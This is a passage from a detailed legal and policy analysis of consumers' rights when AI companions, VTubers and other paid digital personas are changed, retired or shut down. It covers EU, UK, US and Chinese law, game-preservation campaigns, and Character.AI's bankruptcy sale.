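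**Virtual currencies.** Some services sell tokens or gems that users spend on gifts to streamers or extras for a companion. This makes it harder to keep track of the cost. Under Article 14, traders would have to show the price in real money beside the price in tokens. If minors are known to use a product, the currency would have to be off by default until a parent approved it. Game companies would also have to disclose the odds in paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes, and could not sell them to under-18s.

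Every online subscription would need a cancel button. A free trial could not become a paid plan without the customer's active agreement, and customers would get a reminder before each renewal. These measures would help someone who has forgotten a membership or been putting off leaving a companion. They would do less for a fan who wants to keep the subscription but with the old character.

The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that a short time to redesign so many websites and apps.

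### Objections to the proposal

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, called addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. It is right about the medical evidence, but regulating the farewell tactics is fair even if no one is addicted, because people stayed after they had decided to leave, without enjoying it more.

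The dispute also affects the estimated benefits. The Commission expects the rules to save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or more than €8 billion a year, and to cost businesses €678 million a year. Including the value of lost time raises the benefit to €13.7 billion a year. That larger figure depends on deciding which hours people wasted and which they enjoyed, and that is hard for an outsider to judge when someone spends an evening with a favourite character.

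Other critics want the act to go further. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them engaged. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in, though this group was already sympathetic, so the figure is weak evidence of wider public opinion. Domínguez de Olazábal also expects a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls tiresome until people blame the law, and worries that a company could cite its off switch as a defence against charges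 of manipulation.

This criticism is especially strong for companion apps. The users with most reason to switch off a character's pleading are the ones most attached to the character, and turning the pleading off may feel like rejecting somebody. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy paper written before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that manipulative design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. A switch does not change those incentives, because the company still earns more from everyone who leaves the pleading on.

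Critics also disagree about how the law should treat vulnerable consumers. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new test adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, noting that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough to meet the test, although it is what companion apps most often offer to relieve, and a fan in the first days after a sudden termination would have a better case.

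Critics also object to the form of the law. Sibony and colleagues call its title a misnomer because the act would cover shops and doorstep sales as well as websites. The Commission could add new digital tricks to the blacklist on its own, but not new offline ones, such as a high-pressure sales tactic at a concert stall. Germany's government argued in October that the EU should amend the existing directives instead, and that nobody had adequately shown the need for a regulation.

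## What does consumer law require when a paid persona changes or disappears?

The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, but consumers in the EU already have some rights when a company changes a digital service they pay for. British and American consumers have fewer. In all three places, a fan's rights depend first on what they bought and from whom.

### Who has a contract with whom?

A Replika subscriber can enforce a contract against Luka, the company that owns Replika. VTuber fans often have no such contract with the VTuber's agency. They normally buy YouTube channel memberships from YouTube, which passes part of the fee to the channel's owner. Members get a badge, custom emojis and members-only videos for a month at a time, with no promise that the character will still be there next year. Fans who buy a plush toy from the agency's own shop do have a contract with the agency, but it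 effectively ends when the toy arrives. Members of a paid fan club run by the agency are in a better position because they have paid the agency for continuing access to its characters.

Someone who only watches usually has no claim, though the EU makes a partial exception. The Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), also protects people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to run the service or meet its legal duties. This could help a free user of a companion app if the app's owner also uses the chats for advertising. It does little for viewers of Fang Taozi's clips, who give their data to the video platform and not to the character's owner.

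The directive excludes services that are not themselves digital, even if the seller delivers them online. An agency could argue that this exclusion covers a VTuber's live show, because a human performer supplies most of it. A chatbot's owner could hardly argue this, since software produces everything the user pays for. Fans of a character with no human behind it may therefore have stronger protection than fans of a VTuber.

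Even when the platform is the seller, public statements by companies further up the supply chain, such as an agency that advertised a year of members' streams, partly determine what buyers may reasonably expect. If the platform had to refund members because the agency dismissed a performer, it could try to recover the money from the agency under national rules.

### When may an owner change a paid service?

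Under the directive, a digital service must match what the contract promised and what consumers can reasonably expect from a service of that type. A subscription must do so for its whole term. Lawyers call this conformity. An owner may always make the changes that conformity requires, such as security fixes. Article 19 governs changes that go further. It applies to services that the owner supplies over a period, under contracts made since 1 January 2022, and it sets four conditions:

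1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The owner informs the consumer clearly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the owner also gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change and its date, and mention the consumer's right to leave or any option to keep the old version.

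A consumer who suffers more than minor harm may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The period runs from the notice or the change, whichever comes later, so if an owner changes a persona without telling anyone, the period arguably never begins.

Consumers lose the right to leave if the owner lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who would then have lost any right to leave. The exception would not have covered free users, assuming the directive protected them at all. Luka also restored the old Replika, but only seven weeks after an unannounced change. Users who bought lifetime subscriptions before 2022 could not have relied on Article 19 at all.

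The term "valid reason" is fairly open. The directive's preamble mentions adapting to new technology, coping with more users and other important operational reasons. Replacing a model that its supplier has withdrawn would surely qualify, as would adding a filter that a regulator had demanded. Switching to a cheaper model that makes the character duller is harder to defend. Article 19 has no exception for emergencies, though a court could accept very short notice as reasonable if an authority had ordered the owner to act at once, as Italy's did with Replika.

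### Is a change of personality "more than minor"?

The directive does not define "minor". According to the preamble, the assessment should be objective and should consider the purpose of the service and the main features normal for its type, so one user's grief would not settle the matter. An owner could point out that the user can still log in, send messages and receive replies, and that the contract never mentioned a sense of humour.

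That defence is weak for a companion app, because people pay mostly for the manner of its replies. A Replika "partner" that rejects affection no longer serves the purpose Luka offered it for. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on companions that turn cold would also help a claimant, because they suggest that the reaction is not limited to a few heartbroken users. A court should probably find that such a change does more than minor harm.

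A new model that is slightly wordier would not meet the test. Cases in between are difficult. A user can show with old chat logs that a companion has lost a function, such as its memory of two years of conversations, but people will argue about whether it has stopped being funny. Fans of a public character could play old and new recordings to the court. If an agency had changed the performer, as in the Game Club Project, the recordings would show the difference within seconds, though this would matter only if the directive covers the service.

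The consumer may also have to prove more under Article 19 than elsewhere in the directive. When a service fails to conform, the trader has to prove that the failure was minor, but Article 19 has no such requirement.

### How much money comes back?

Suppose a fan pays 60 euros for a year of access to a persona, or five euros a month. After four months the owner changes the character, and the fan ends the contract. Under Article 19, the directive's ordinary refund rule in Article 16 then applies. The owner keeps the price of the months in which the service conformed, and refunds the price of any months in which it didn't, plus whatever the fan paid in advance for the remaining term. If the fan leaves on the day of the change, eight months remain and the refund is 40 euros.

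The sum can change if the fan waits. Many people would try the new version for a while, and the 30-day period gives them time to do so. If the owner met all the conditions and the retuned service still conforms, the fan has to pay for the extra month.

| What the fan does | Refund |
|---|---|
| Leaves on the day of the change | €40 |
| Leaves a month later, and the retuned service conforms | €35 |
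| Leaves a month later, and the retuned service does not conform | €40 |
| Stays for the year and gets a price reduction because the non-conforming service is worth half as much | €20 |

A fan can get the price reduction in the last row only if the service fails to conform, the owner hasn't fixed it, and the fan can show how much less the service is worth. The fifty per cent figure is invented, and a real figure for a lost personality would be hard to establish.

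The fan must tell the owner that they are ending the contract. Stopping logging in is not enough, and switching off automatic renewal probably isn't either. The owner then has 14 days to refund the fan by the same payment method and may not charge a fee.

A fan whose persona disappears is in much the same position. An owner who announces four months into a one-year subscription that it will close the service owes the fan a refund for the remaining eight months. Monthly subscribers would get back a few weeks' fee at most. The rule fits lifetime subscriptions badly, because it divides the price by the length of the contract and a lifetime has no fixed length. A court would have to choose a period to calculate what Luka owed a lifetime subscriber.

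When an agency retires one character out of many, someone who pays for the whole group's fan club still has access to everyone else. The directive protects a buyer's particular purpose only if the buyer told the trader about it before the sale and the trader accepted it, but hardly any fans tell the agency before joining that they are paying for one particular character.

### Can a fan demand the old character back?

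Article 19 specifies no remedy when an owner ignores its conditions. A fan would argue that the service no longer conforms, and the first remedy for non-conformity is the right to have the service fixed, free of charge and within a reasonable time. This is the closest that EU consumer law comes to restoring a persona. It would be most useful soon after a software change, when the owner still has the old prompt and model and could switch back quickly.

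The owner can refuse to restore a persona if doing so is impossible or disproportionately expensive. A company cannot bring back a model that its supplier has deleted, force a performer to return, or lawfully restore something that a regulator has banned. When the owner refuses on these grounds, the fan can seek money instead.

A consumer who leaves a service can ask for the content they provided or created, such as pictures or stories, in a common machine-readable format, unless it is useless outside the service. It is unclear whether this covers the character's messages in a companion app. EU data protection law separately governs personal data and may give access to more of the chat, but a transcript does not let the user keep talking to the character.

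### Can the owner write its way out?

Terms of service commonly reserve the right to change or discontinue anything at any time. In the EU, such a clause cannot remove the rights described above. Under Article 22 of the directive, a term that reduces those rights does not bind the consumer if the parties agreed to it before the owner told the consumer about the change. Once fans know about the change, they can accept a deal, such as three free months in exchange for staying.

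An owner can lower expectations in advance only by telling the buyer specifically how the service departs from what is normal and getting the buyer's express and separate acceptance, so a sentence deep in the terms would not be enough.

A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms also restricts contracts that a business drafts and the consumer cannot negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that let a seller alter a product's characteristics without a valid reason. A clause that allowed an agency to "replace, modify or retire any character at its sole discretion" looks much like one of these. The list is only indicative, so a court would still have to decide whether the clause is unfair.

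### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before member states had to apply the Digital Content Directive, and it relies on its own *Consumer Rights Act 2015*. Section 40 lets a trader modify digital content if the contract gives it that right, but the modified version must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The trader may improve features or add new ones, as long as the content still matches its original description. According to the government's explanatory notes, the Act allows this because asking for consent to every update would create problems for business.

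The Act has no equivalent of the EU's 30-day right to leave, so a British fan has to show that the retuned persona breaks one of the statutory standards. Much depends on how the owner described the persona on the sales page. If it turns cold, it no longer matches the description "loving partner" but arguably still matches "AI companion". A fan whose claim succeeds can ask for a repair and, failing that, an appropriate price reduction, up to the full price.

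Two other details reduce the Act's value to fans. Its digital content rules apply only if the consumer paid something, although CMS's *UK Consumer Rights Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that they can include free content that normally comes with paid goods. A claim about a modification is also treated as arising when the trader first supplied the content. In England the usual time limit for contract claims is six years, so someone who bought a lifetime subscription in 2018 could be out of time before the owner changed anything. Britain's rules on unfair terms also apply to digital contracts, according to Trading Standards' *CRA Digital Content Guidance for Business* (2015). Under these rules, as under the EU's, an unexplained right to alter a product may be unfair.

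### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 19. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general terms. Only the FTC can enforce it, so customers who want to sue have to use contract law or state consumer laws, many of which contain similar bans.

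A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. For a persona, this usually depends on what the owner led people to believe when they paid. A company that sells a "forever" companion while planning to close it in the spring has deceived its customers, but a company that never promised the character would stay the same probably hasn't, even if a change upsets them.

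A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's present chair, insisted on proof of substantial, unavoidable injury when he dissented in an earlier AI case (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a Replika claim would have to concern money rather than grief. Monthly subscribers could have cancelled, so buyers of lifetime plans would have the better case, though Luka would answer that the change protected children.

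American law restricts changes to terms after purchase. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a phone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website. Neither case was about the product, but a persona's owner who sold lifetime access and later rewrote the terms to allow retiring the persona without a refund would face the same objection to changing terms after the sale.

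The FTC may be broadening its idea of deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which developers who "steer" a model's answers towards aims that users don't expect would probably be committing false advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identified no deceived consumer and ignored Supreme Court rulings on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth.

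The proposal is mainly aimed at companies that adjust answers to comply with state AI laws, and its premise is that people buy chatbots for accurate answers. Few people choose a virtual companion for that reason. But if undisclosed steering can mislead customers, an owner who secretly instructed a companion to promote merchandise would be an obvious target. The proposal would fit a secret change of temperament less well.

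### The PlayStation 3 case

A well-documented American dispute about a company removing a feature after sale involved Sony's PlayStation 3. Early models, on sale from November 2006, had a feature called "Other OS" that let owners run the Linux operating system. In April 2010 Sony issued an update that disabled it. Owners who refused the update lost access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. Seven lawsuits followed within weeks, and the court combined them.

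A trial judge dismissed the case, but the customers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014). The claims for breach of warranty failed because Sony had advertised a ten-year lifespan for the console without promising that both functions would last that long, and its terms warned that updates might "cause some loss of functionality".

The claims under California's laws on deception and unfairness survived. The customers alleged that Sony's advertising misled them about what the console could do, and that they paid more because of it. The court accepted this premium as the loss. It also accepted that the alleged injury was unavoidable, because keeping Linux meant giving up the network. A warning in the terms therefore defeated the warranty claims but not the claims about advertising. The ruling is not binding precedent, and it only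 allowed the case to continue.

The case never went to trial. In January 2017 the judge refused to approve a first settlement, partly because the claims process was too difficult for buyers, as Courthouse News reported, and partly because the lawyers had asked for $2.25 million in fees. She approved a second settlement in June 2018, eight years after the update, but customers did not get Linux back. Under the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, Sony paid $3.75 million and admitted no fault. Lawyers' fees and costs took $1.25 million of that, and five named customers received $3,500 each. Sony had emailed nearly seven million potential claimants about the first settlement. Split among all of them, the remaining $2.5 million would have come to about 35 cents each, though only people who filed valid claims were to be paid.

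A lifetime Replika subscriber could similarly argue that Luka advertised a feature, charged extra for it and then removed it. A VTuber fan would struggle to make this argument because the monthly fee bought a month of membership, which the fan received, and it's hard to identify any extra amount paid for the character's future.

### What became of the Replika complaint?

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. They accused the company of deceptive marketing and product design, including advertising aimed at vulnerable people (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode said Replika promised a girlfriend and therapist who would cure loneliness but delivered a platform "engineered to exploit users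 for their time, money, and personal data".

The FTC has announced no action against Luka. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still listed the filing as a complaint in August 2026. Anyone may file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it. The agency also usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't prove that it dropped the matter. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers, but it questioned seven larger companies, including Character.AI, and not Luka.

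State attorneys general have been more active, though mostly on safety. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their own unfair and deceptive practices laws, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. None of this enforcement concerns a company that changed or withdrew a character people loved.

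### When the owner runs out of money

A right to a refund is worth little if the owner cannot pay. Character.AI, the companion service, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it would look for a buyer and wind the platform down if it found none. It continued to bill subscribers in the meantime. It "intended" to notify them in advance if paid features changed, which is a weaker commitment than the duty to do so under EU law. Users could export their data.

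In a bankruptcy, a subscriber who wants a refund becomes one of many creditors, although US law gives some priority to consumers who paid in advance for services they never received. Claims over the previous owner's conduct do not normally pass to a buyer either. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) includes a court notice of a proposed sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could therefore acquire the characters without having to answer complaints about what the previous owner did to them.

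Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI at auction for more than $32 million in cash, plus other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The outcome was good for adult users, but it depended on somebody wanting to buy the business, because no consumer rule obliged anyone to keep the characters running.

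Users also had little influence over who the buyer would be. Forty attorneys general filed a notice asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They worried that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors' use and that the company held private conversations about users' mental health. Their requests dealt with data and children, so a buyer could meet them all and still retune every character, subject to the ordinary rules on notice and refunds.

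### Grief and damages

Refunds are based on the price of the service, which has little to do with how attached the user was. Two people who each paid 60 euros get the same 40 euros back, even if one hardly used the app and the other talked to the character every night. A free user gets nothing back. Small sums also discourage people from suing, although the EU directive requires member states to let bodies such as regulators or consumer organisations take cases on their behalf.

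Whether a user can claim damages for distress depends on national law, because the directive leaves damages to the member states. English courts normally refuse to compensate disappointment over a broken contract unless the contract was meant to provide pleasure or peace of mind. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor whose skiing holiday fell far short of the brochure won £125, about twice what he had paid. A contract for a companion app that promises comfort looks more like a holiday contract than a broadband contract. American courts generally award damages for emotional distress only if serious distress was a particularly likely result of the breach, and the classic examples are contracts with undertakers.

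A user who tried either argument would first have to prove that the owner broke the contract, which is difficult if the owner has a well-drafted contract and a valid reason, and gave proper notice. The user would then have to persuade a judge that grief for a chatbot was foreseeable. The owner's own advertising might be the best evidence, since a company that sells a character as a husband or wife would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a customer's grief.

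## Do the proposals to keep online games playable offer a model?

Consumer law may get fans some of their money back when a persona disappears, but seldom brings the persona back. Players of online video games want publishers to leave a game working after ending support for it, and a bill to that effect passed the lower house of California's legislature in May 2026.

### The Crew and the Stop Killing Games campaign

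Many games now work only while connected to the publisher's servers. In 2024 the French company Ubisoft switched off the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game that people mainly played alone, and it stopped working for everyone. The company offered refunds to people who had bought it "recently", without defining the word, then began revoking licences, which removed the game from players' devices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026). About 12 million people had played *The Crew*, and some had bought a physical copy shortly before the shutdown, according to TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*. Ubisoft faces lawsuits in California and in France, where the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir is suing.

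The shutdown led to a campaign called Stop Killing Games, which wants publishers to leave each game playable when they stop supporting it, for example by adding an offline mode or letting players run their own servers. It does not ask for ownership of the game, the right to make money from it, or further spending by the publisher. The organisers told EU officials that the rule should cover only games that companies have yet to develop, because designing a game from the start to remain playable is much cheaper than rebuilding an old one.

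### The European Commission's refusal

The campaign used a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign it and it reaches a minimum number of signatures in each of at least a quarter of the member states. The Commission doesn't have to propose a law. This petition gathered 1,294,188 verified signatures and reached the minimum in 24 countries, according to the European Commission (2026).

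On 16 June 2026 the European Commission refused the proposal for a legal duty to keep games playable. Its *On the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026) concludes that such a duty "would not be proportionate".

- Copyright lets the owner of a game decide whether, how and for how long others may use it.
- Games often contain music, brands or software that the publisher has licensed for a limited time, and the server software may be a trade secret.
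- Publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and new licences, when a survey had found that 26 per cent of European developers lost their jobs within a year.
- Players could face security and safety risks once nobody was maintaining the game.
- Consumer law already entitles some players to a refund.

The cost argument is weaker for future games than for existing ones, and the petition covered only future games. Refunds also don't give players what they want. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told the Commission that players mainly want to keep their games, not to receive compensation. It also said that some single-player games contact the publisher only to check who is playing, so they could easily keep working without that contact. The Commission did not propose a rule even for those games.

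The Commission promised instead that by the end of 2026 it would start talks on a voluntary industry code for closing games and cover shutdowns in a report on the Digital Content Directive. The campaign complained that Ubisoft and the lobby group Video Games Europe had met the Commission privately two weeks before the decision. Its founder, Ross Scott, said that change was still coming and that the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*). By October he was attacking a different EU plan, the KIDS Act (Parker, 2026, *Advocacy Group Stop Killing Games Sounds Alarm On EU Kids Act*). The British government had said in 2025 that it had no plans to change its own law.

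### California's AB 1921

Assembly Member Chris Ward introduced Assembly Bill 1921, the Protect Our Games Act, in February 2026. It left a publisher free to keep a game running for as long as it liked. A publisher that wanted to stop would have had to give 60 days' notice and then offer buyers at least one alternative. GovBuddy's *AB 1921* (2026) reproduces the version of 23 June, in which the options were:

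1. a version of the game that works without the publisher;
2. a patch that makes the buyer's existing copy work without the publisher;
3. a refund of the highest price the publisher had charged in the previous 12 months;
4. the documentation that players need to run their own server;
5. the server software itself.

The bill's test was whether buyers could still use the game's core features, given how the publisher had advertised them. It applied to games first sold or re-released from 2028, but exempted free games and subscription services. Only public prosecutors could enforce it.

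The industry's trade body, the Entertainment Software Association, objected that buyers get a licence and not indefinite access, and that no other digital product has to stay available for ever. It also raised the problem of expired licences for music and people's likenesses, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026). At a Senate hearing its representative, Jennifer Gibbons, called player-run servers piracy and said they lacked the publishers' safety controls. She said notice and refunds were already standard practice, and gave the example of Sony, which refunded every buyer when it closed *Concord* after two weeks. She also cited *The Crew*, although by her own account its players got notice but no refund. FKKS's *Sending Games to a Farm Upstate*, a law firm's commentary, argues that publishers cannot feasibly turn games built for continuous online play into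 offline products.

Gibbons also complained that someone who had played for ten years could claim a refund. Ward accepted the point and offered to shrink refunds over time, so that a buyer halfway through a set period would get half the money back. But he had not settled the length of the period, and some senators found the list of options confusing. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas saying that she agreed with refunds and wished the bill had dealt only with them.

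The Assembly had passed the bill by 43 votes to 16, but it failed in the Senate committee on 29 June. The vote was four to three in favour, and a bill needs a majority of all 11 members. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2026) lists Smallwood-Cuevas and Caroline Menjivar among the four members who did not vote. Both had questioned Ward closely, and their two votes would have been enough to pass it. The committee agreed unanimously that it could reconsider the bill, but LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) lists no later action, and Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026) reports that the two-year session has since ended. Supporters would need a new bill. The campaign says it will try again, with "the funding to do this properly", and is also considering a federal bill, according to Video Games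 Chronicle's *US bill requiring paid games to be playable after they shut down*.

### Telling buyers that they have only a licence

California already has a milder law, AB 2426, which took effect on 1 January 2025. With some exceptions, a company may not use words such as "buy" or "purchase" for a digital good unless it makes clear that the customer is getting a licence. The company can either have the customer actively acknowledge the licence, its restrictions and the seller's power to revoke access, or display a plain statement with a link to the full terms. The law covers apps, games, books, music and video.

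A companion app that sold a "lifetime" character in California might therefore have to warn buyers that they were getting a licence. That would help someone deciding whether to pay $300 at once or $20 a month. But the warning concerns access, and a user whose companion turns cold still has access. Fans would also need notice that the app's owner may change the character's personality.

Disclosure can also weaken the case for stronger protections. The Entertainment Software Association cited AB 2426 as a reason to reject AB 1921, arguing that buyers now knew what they were getting. But someone who knows that a company may withdraw a character can still be badly hurt when it does, and usually cannot buy the same character from another seller on better terms.

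### Which remedies would work for a persona?

Game publishers could keep a game running, release a version that works without their support, or refund players. These remedies fit some personas much better than others.

| Persona | Continued support | Offline release | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing software, such as Hatsune Miku | Hardly needed | Easy | Simple, because the program has a price |
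| AI celebrity, such as Yuri | Possible while the owner can pay for it | Conceivable, but only as private copies | Little to refund, because most fans watch free |
| Companion character, such as a Replika | Possible while the owner can pay for it | Conceivable, if the owner may release the model | Works for subscriptions, poorly for past extras |
| VTuber | Only if the performer agrees | Impossible, except for recordings | Works for unused membership, not for past gifts |

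**Continued support.** Neither the campaign nor Ward asked for permanent support, and it would be harder to justify for personas than for games. An AI character costs money each time it replies, and the company that supplies the model may withdraw it. A VTuber's agency could keep the character going only by making someone continue to perform, which no court would order. At most, the law could hold owners to a minimum period of support that they had promised.

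Singing software comes closest to a traditional game, because it runs on the songwriter's computer and songwriters can keep making songs with it after the company that owns it loses interest. If the program needed an online check to start, the company could remove the check with a patch, as AB 1921 would have allowed for games.

An owner could in principle hand over an AI character's model, instructions, filters and stored memory. The user of an AI companion could then keep the character and the history they share. The practical obstacles are similar to those for games, but larger. The model might need a far more powerful computer than the user owns, and AB 1921 let publishers hand over demanding server software only if buyers could reasonably obtain the equipment. An owner that rents its model has no right to release it. It could supply the instructions and memory for use with another model,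 but the character might then feel like a different individual, as the replacement did to users who lost GPT-4o.

The Commission's safety concern is also more serious here. A racing game without maintenance may have bugs, but a companion without its filters could send sexual messages to a child or encourage someone to harm themselves, and nobody could correct it. A celebrity's stored memory also raises a privacy problem, since Yuri's memory includes comments by fans.

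An offline release would also leave a celebrity's fans with less in common. If each fan of Yuri had a copy at home, the copies would have different conversations and gradually diverge, and there would be no new concert to discuss. A group of fans could run one shared version, but to publish its songs they would need rights in the character, which the games campaign expressly does not seek. Miku's fans have some such rights in her, but only because Crypton chose to grant them.

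A VTuber's agency could release only the avatar and the recordings, and the avatar cannot talk without its performer. The agency could train a voice generator on years of streams, but that would replace the performer with an imitation of her own voice, quite possibly against her wishes. At the hearing, Menjivar raised the related question of whether artists would still be paid if their voice or likeness stayed in a game after the licence had expired. Ward conceded that someone could in theory use AI to turn such material into something new. The closest equivalent to an offline version of a VTuber is an archive that fans may download, provided the performer's rights and any music licences allow it.

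Since 2015, an exemption in American copyright law has let people who own a complete game bypass its online check once the publisher has shut down the server that the check relies on. The exemption does not cover games whose content is stored mainly on the publisher's computers. Even if regulators extended it to other software, it would not help users of a typical companion app, because the character is stored on the company's servers.

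**Refunds** work when a fan has paid for time that the owner has not yet provided, as existing EU rules recognise. They work poorly for small gifts. Someone who sends a VTuber ten euros a month for four years has spent 480 euros, but each message received attention when it was sent, so there is no unused part to return. Only unspent balances are easy to refund. The Commission says that players should get back in-game currency they have bought but not spent, and the same reasoning should apply to a companion app's tokens.

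Ward's shrinking refund makes sense for a game, since a buyer who has played for ten years has had good value. But a fan who has followed a persona for ten years probably has the most to lose and would get nothing. AB 1921's exemptions for subscriptions and free services would have had a similar effect if applied to personas, because those are most of the ways fans follow them.

The duty to give notice carries over best. In the Commission's view, EU law already requires a publisher that has decided to close a game to tell players, because they might otherwise keep buying things in it. Similarly, an agency that had decided to retire a character in March would probably have to tell fans if it kept selling them tokens for that character's streams over the winter.

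### The prospects for a right to survival

The two defeats suggest that a general right to a persona's survival has little chance for now. The games campaign had over a million signatures. People had bought the games outright, often for $60 or more, and many of the games could run without the publisher. Fans of personas have usually paid for something less definite or paid nothing. The copyright objection is also stronger against these fans, because the character itself is the owner's property. The Commission noted that trade marks can protect characters' names and catchphrases.

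Lawmakers objected much less to refunds and advance notice. The EU's consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, said that publishers should reimburse players if a game ends sooner than they could reasonably expect, according to the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026). California's bill failed partly because senators who wanted to help players were unsure what it required. A simpler bill limited to notice and refunds might have passed.

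Neither decision is final, and neither was about personas. The French case against Ubisoft may matter more to fans than the petition did, if the court decides how long a buyer can expect a game with no stated end date to last. The same question arises for anyone with a lifetime subscription to a companion app. The Commission thinks the answer depends on the nature of the service, how the company marketed it, and how long similar services normally last. No EU court has ruled on the question, and companion apps are too new for anyone to say how long they normally last.

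Fans might do better to ask for a narrow rule for characters that companies sell outright and that could run on the buyer's own device, such as singing software and perhaps future downloadable companions. Such a rule would not have protected Kiryu Coco, Gawr Gura or Replika in 2023.

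## What do the new laws on human-like AI require?

Since 2025, China and several American states have made rules specifically for AI that behaves like a person. These rules mainly aim to prevent dependence, protect children and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, whereas consumer law and the proposals on games treat a persona as a product that somebody has bought. China's rules are the broadest. By the day they took effect, three of the country's largest technology companies had withdrawn characters that some users had talked to for years.

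### China's rules on emotional AI

Five government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. This includes companionship, care and emotional support, whether in text, pictures, sound or video. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, teaching and research are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

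Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the word "continuing" as the key to this definition in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a briefing by the law firm Han Kun. The rules cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a shop's chatbot.

A companion app like Replika clearly fits the definition, but a VTuber does not, because the performer supplies the personality. Fang Taozi's videos are made with AI but do not respond to the viewer, so they probably fall outside it too. Yuri is harder to classify, because a concert is hardly a continuing emotional interaction with each audience member, but the interactive comics that use Yuri as the entry point to AI companions come much closer.

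Article 8 concerns excessive catering to users, emotional dependence or addiction, and damage to users' real relationships, but translations differ on how these are connected. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists them in English as alternatives, any one of which is forbidden. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa reads more like a causal sequence, in which catering to users makes them dependent and so damages their relationships. Under the English version, a company could break the rule by making a lonely adult dependent on a character even if the adult had no friendships to damage, while under the Japanese version a regulator would also have to show the damage.

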